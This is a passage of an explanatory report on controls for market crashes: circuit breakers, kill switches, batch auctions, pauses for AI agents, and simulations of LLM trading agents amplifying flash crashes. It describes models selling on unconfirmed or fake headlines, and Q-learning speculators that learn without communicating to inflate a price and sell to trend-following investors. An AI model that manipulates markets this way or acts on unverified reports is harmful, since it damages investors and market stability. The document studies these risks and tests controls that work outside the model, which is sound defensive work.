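The researchers also looked for the effect in E-Mini trading from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's summary for MIT Sloan, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, volatility and trading volume rose as the market got closer to a threshold, sharp falls became more likely, and the rise in volatility accelerated. This fits the model, but the distance to a 7% threshold mostly reflects how far the market has already fallen that day, and markets tend to be more volatile after large falls whether or not a halt is near.

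The exchanges' study found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%. Five days later it fell 12.18% and stopped short of 13%. This is weak evidence, because the index had fallen at least 6% on only five days since LULD began, all in March 2020. A magnet effect can also push prices towards a threshold without always making them reach it. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* reports a magnet effect in Chinese share-index futures.

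The Chinese design was probably more exposed to this problem. Its first threshold was low for a market where large daily moves were common. The second was only two percentage points further down, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to fear being locked in until the next day. Chen recommends using wider thresholds in more volatile markets and triggering halts on direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of price alone. In the model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, basing halts on volatility instead of the price level weakens the magnet effect.

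### Limits on single firms, and batch auctions

Other rules act on one firm at a time. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. They must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price or size. In the EU, the regulation RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. This is a form of kill switch, a control that stops one agent or firm from trading without relying on the agent to comply.

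These rules aim to limit the first disturbance and how much any one firm can add to it. They matter because a single faulty program can do great damage. On 1 August 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and the SEC later penalised Knight for inadequate controls.

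But a limit on each firm does not control their combined trading. No sensible check would block an order for 10 shares, yet in the illustration, 250 agents each selling 10 shares were enough to bring the gain to 1. A kill switch can even raise the gain if it removes a firm that was buying. It also leaves the firm with its existing position, which someone may have to unwind in a falling market.

In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more fundamental change, the frequent batch auction. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so being a fraction of a millisecond faster is worth a lot of money. When the E-Mini's price moves, for example, fast traders race to trade against SPY quotes that market makers have not yet updated.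 Market makers lose money in these races and protect themselves by offering worse prices or smaller quantities. In a batch auction, a market maker would have until the end of the interval to update a quote, and traders who want to profit from the news would have to compete on price.

Batching would affect the loop mainly through liquidity, since market makers could offer to buy more shares. Buy and sell orders that arrive in the same interval also offset each other directly, instead of moving the price one after another. But batching gives people little time to step in. With ten auctions a second, a loop with a gain of 1.08 per auction would still double a disturbance in about a second. The proposal mainly addresses the costs of the speed race, and its value in a crash depends on whether the extra liquidity remains when prices become erratic.

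### Pauses for AI agents

Hammond and colleagues suggest similar controls for groups of AI agents. They propose enforced pauses, with the trading halts of 2010 as a precedent, and a return to earlier strategies when a system's behaviour crosses some threshold. They also suggest staggering model updates and limiting how many agents interact, either with a direct cap or by charging more when many are active, as cities do on congested roads.

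Capping the number of agents is the most direct way to limit the feedback loop's gain. But the right cap depends on price impact, which rises in a crisis, and a few large agents can sell as much as many small ones. Staggering updates would keep a new fault from reaching every agent at once, but would do little about a weakness that all versions of a model share. Going back to an earlier strategy helps if the new one caused the trouble. But the old strategy may be no safer if market conditions have changed, and switching all agents back at once could cause another disturbance.

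In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech on 30 June, Sarah Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, not a firm proposal, and noted that trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. A guardrail that stopped only the faulty model would fall between a circuit breaker and a kill switch, because it would apply across firms but let other traders continue. To use it, an exchange would need to know which model had chosen each order.

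Breeden also discussed agents that shop and pay on people's behalf, but it is less clear what a pause would act on in their case. A stock exchange can halt a share because trades pass through venues that follow common rules and there is a public price to compare with a threshold. Amazon could similarly have frozen the price of the book about flies. If shopping agents deal with thousands of merchants through different companies' systems, no single operator can stop them all, and there may be no common price to trigger a halt.

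A payment network could block transactions, but only after the agents had agreed on them. The company that runs a model could suspend every agent that depends on it, but this would also halt agents that are doing unrelated work, and agents on other models would keep running. Stopping an agent partway through a task may also cause problems. An investor whose order does not go through still has the same shares and cash, but an agent paused while booking a trip may have paid for a flight without reserving a hotel.

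## Simulated crashes among LLM trading agents

Most evidence on whether agents built on language models could start or deepen a crash comes from simulations. The most detailed simulation is in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which is also the source of some numbers in the earlier illustrations. The researchers first recorded how three models trade, then put hundreds of agents that imitate those models into an artificial market.

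### How three models trade

The models were OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. Each received a set of 108 market snapshots three times. A snapshot showed a stock's price over the last five minutes and a holding of 300 shares, and the model had to give one order to buy, sell or hold. The price changes ranged from −6% to +6%. In half the snapshots the investor had just bought the shares, and in the other half the shares were worth 3% less than the investor had paid. Half of all the snapshots also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

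When shown that headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always selling the whole holding. Without it, the models behaved quite differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the shares were already at a loss. Gemini often bought more after a fall if its shares were new purchases, but sometimes sold if they were already at a loss.

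The researchers also tested the models on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time in response to a fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 2000. In response to a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna nearly always held, usually saying that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold 96% of the time when the tweet said "the President", but 28% of the time when it kept Barack Obama's name. When Gemini didn't sell on the version with Obama's name, it mostly mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. It had apparently recognised a famous case, which would not help it detect a new hoax.

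### Three shocks

The artificial market runs for an hour and has one stock, worth $100. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares per second for each dollar of difference. Each LLM agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, the time one published trading agent took to make a decision. The agents start at different moments, and each buys or sells with the probabilities recorded from its model. The researchers ran every setting 50 times with different random noise and counted a fall of 5% or more as a flash crash.

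A short calculation explains most of the results. The price stops falling roughly when value traders buy as fast as everyone else sells, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

Two of the three shocks are large sales by an outside program. In the smaller, the program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a price drop of $2.50, and the simulated price falls 2.6%. In the larger, which stands in for the 2010 crash, the program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. The formula gives a drop of $9.17, and the simulated price falls 9.2%.

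The remaining shock is the false headline, which lowers the price by 0.1% without any agents. It causes a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. Results are similar for the other two models. In one run with 400 agents, nothing happens for four minutes while the agents work on their decisions. The price then falls to about $91 and recovers within minutes.

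By the formula, 200 agents selling 300 shares each over 240 seconds should lower the price by only $3.10. But their orders arrive unevenly, and price impact rises with volatility, so a cluster of orders can lower it by much more. In simulations with constant price impact, 200 agents never caused a crash, although 400 still always did.

Agents reacting to the price cause hardly any of the headline crash, since they would sell on the headline anyway. The two outside sales test the feedback loop better. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the small sale leads to an average fall of 6.7% instead of 2.6%, and the large sale to 17.3% instead of 9.2%. With 800, the large sale leads to a fall of 23.7%. Gemini agents add much less because they do some buying as the price falls. With 800 of them, the large sale leads to a fall of 11.6%. Luna agents add nothing to the fall because they don't sell on price alone.

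Faster agents make the crash worse. If 400 DeepSeek agents decide every 60 seconds, the large sale leads to a 35.9% fall. The same formula suggests that this is because value traders have less time to absorb the same number of shares. If all 400 agents sold within a minute, they would sell 2,000 shares a second, and value traders would buy that many only if the price fell by $25. Adding the original 9.2% fall gives a total of about 34%.

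### Controls that worked, and one that backfired

The researchers then tested several controls. An order freeze stops agents from placing new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute (roughly 0.2% in this quiet market). Loss limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% and cap its holding at 300 shares. A source check lets agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The freeze and the loss limits run outside the language model, so they don't have to wait for its answer, and misleading text can't keep them from triggering. The table gives the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents.

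| Setting | False headline | Small sale | Large sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| LULD only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

LULD, the price-band rule for individual shares, did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs, because the fall takes around four minutes and the band follows the price down. The simulation may slightly understate LULD's effectiveness, since it moves the band constantly and the real rule would have paused trading during the similar fall in the earlier example.

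A stop-loss, which sells automatically once an investor has lost a set amount, did far worse than no control at all. With a 3% trigger, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. The first automatic sales pushed other agents past their triggers, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs. A loss limit that stops trading instead of selling breaks this chain. This may be the study's most practical warning, since many investors use stop-losses to protect themselves.

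The agents' ordinary trading can trigger the freeze unnecessarily. With 400 Gemini agents, the freeze halts trading an average of 2.4 times per calm hour. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so the agents cannot trade for 24 minutes of that hour. Raising the trigger from three standard deviations to five reduces the average to 1.5 halts.

The researchers also tested whether a freeze traps investors when bad news is true, by letting the stock's real value fall 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held the stock. With the freeze and loss limits, the price settled close to the new value. That result depends on value traders who know at once what the stock is worth. Real investors may take hours to work that out, and someone who needs cash may not be able to wait.

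The researchers reviewed 15 published trading-agent designs, none of which describes a halt that works without calling the model. None of the code released for seven of them enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model.

### How much depends on the set-up

Staggering the agents' decisions makes crashes much less common, but adding more agents offsets this. When each agent has its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crash the market in only 13% of headline runs, while 600 crash it in 97%. Similarly, splitting each agent's sale into four smaller orders prevents every crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

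Mixing the three models does little to protect the market from the headline, since 200 agents still crash it in 92% of runs. Mixing does help against falling prices, as the large sale leads to a fall of 12.8% instead of 17.3% when a third of the agents use Luna.

The researchers also gave agents one of five personas, such as a retiree or a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the personas cut headline crashes to 4% of runs, because the buy-and-hold and value investors kept their shares. But with 400 Luna agents, the personas newly amplified crashes, because momentum traders, who follow recent price moves, sold when the price fell. This deepened the large crash to 12.7% and turned the small sale into a flash crash every time. A model can therefore look harmless with one prompt but still amplify a crash when the prompt changes.

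The simulated stock is thinly traded, and a $12 million sale over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%. In a market ten times as deep, a crash takes about ten times as many agents. Each agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, probably more than most small investors would put into one company. However, the simulated value traders buy more as the price falls, whereas many real buyers withdrew in the 2010 flash crash, so a real crash could go deeper than the simulated one.

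Each agent decides from a single prompt, without doing research or remembering its earlier trades. To check the results based on recorded probabilities, the researchers had Luna make live decisions for 200 agents after the headline, using prices that the agents had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the recorded probabilities. They did not run this check for the crashes that start with falling prices, where the loop matters most. Those results rely on nine recorded answers for each market state and on snapshots that stop at a 6% fall, so they are partly a guess about how DeepSeek would trade halfway through a 17% crash. Resampling the answers changes the 17.3% figure only slightly, to between 15.8% and 18.1%, but the share of runs in which the small sale becomes a flash crash with 300 DeepSeek agents varies from 40% to 100%.

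### Do LLM agents act alike?

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Central Bank, used LLM agents to simulate investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund, and found that identical agents can disagree. Investors should all stay if the fund's investments are healthy enough and all leave if they are bad enough. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do, because the fund may be unable to pay those who stay if many investors leave.

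In that middle range, LLM investors with the same instructions formed different expectations about one another, so some left, others stayed, and the outcome was hard to predict. Their choices became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's health. This information gave each investor a reason to prefer one choice, and theory predicts that investors in this position will settle on a common cut-off for leaving. *Ex Machina*, the full working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, also found that needless withdrawals by LLM investors increase as the fund's assets become harder to sell.

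Programs using Q-learning had the opposite problem. When the fund sometimes defaulted, they all withdrew, even if its investments were strong. Q-learning is a form of trial and error in which a program keeps a score for each possible action and updates it after seeing the result. Each default lowered the score for staying invested, and a program that rarely stays invested has little chance to learn that doing so is usually profitable. Anand and colleagues conclude that the type of AI matters as much as the state of the economy.

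Their LLM result is largely compatible with the selling in response to headlines. In the middle range of the fund game, agents have no reason to prefer either answer, whereas a report of an accounting investigation is a clear reason to sell. LLM agents may therefore act alike mainly when their information favours one action, whether or not that information is true.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether more capable models act more alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how each responded to the gap between a stock's price and its value. After removing that response from each model's behaviour, they found that the remaining behaviour was more similar between pairs of more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

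If N models have leftovers with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, about half as much. So no matter how many such models trade together, their errors cancel out no better than those of two independent models. The link with capability is less certain because it comes from 21 pairs of just seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

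Similarity among agents can also make prices more accurate. In a simulated market with accurate information, replacing random traders with LLM agents brought the price closer to the stock's value. But when every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly reflects how readily they follow instructions. Still, it supports the finding about headlines: shared false information is a problem even when the agents run on different models.

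### Speculators that exploit trend-followers

The agents described so far amplify price movements without gaining from them. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators that amplify them for profit. These speculators are Q-learning programs with an added ability to plan ahead, not language models. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes how, after good news about a stock, the programs buy together and push the price above the stock's value. The rise attracts investors who follow trends, and the programs gradually sell to them. The programs learn this strategy without communicating.

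Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* why such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others, and if no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish whoever failed to cooperate. The programs overcame both problems when trend-following was strong. The speculators learn to trigger the feedback loop that the trend-followers create.

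Goldstein argues that results like these should carry over to real markets, because AI agents can't distinguish an experiment from a real market. This is reasonable for a Q-learning program, whose only information is its own past trades. But Gemini recognised the 2013 hoax, which suggests the argument is less convincing for language models.

### Present exposure

In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are comparing LLM portfolio managers with rule-based ones to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and no results appear to have come out since.

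Small investors may be adopting autonomous AI faster than the trading firms in Breeden's speech, which mostly limited it to lower-risk work. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites more than 150,000 accounts that let AI agents trade at the US broker Robinhood by September 2026. Robinhood had opened options trading by agents to all its US customers in July. In a market five times as deep as the simulated one, the headline crash took 1,500 agents, equal to about 1% of those accounts. But those agents would all need to hold the same stock and make decisions like one of the tested models. The number of accounts doesn't show how much money they hold or which models they use.

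### Shopping agents

A similar loop could arise among shopping agents. Suppose five sellers offer the same kettle for $20, and 1,000 agents each buy one a day, 200 from each seller. One seller cuts its price by 1%, to $19.80. Human shoppers might switch gradually, since some wouldn't notice and others would prefer a familiar shop. If every agent picks the lowest price, all 1,000 orders go to that seller at once. It may not have enough kettles, and the other four sell nothing.

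If the other sellers use pricing programs, one of them will probably undercut the new price by another 1%, and all the orders will move again. Each cut leads to another of about the same size, so the gain is roughly 1. At one cut every 20 minutes, the price would fall below $15 after 29 cuts, or just under ten hours. Shoppers would benefit at first, but sellers would swing between no orders and more than they could fill, and some might stop selling kettles. In June, Breeden noted that consumers mostly used agents for recommendations and still bought the products themselves, which slows this kind of loop.

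Experiments outside markets also suggest that the number of agents matters. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a game in which pairs of LLM agents each choose a word and earn a reward if they match. As the agents changed partners, each group settled on one word, sometimes one that its members were less likely to pick when choosing alone. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A trial with a few dozen agents could therefore mislead researchers about how thousands would behave.
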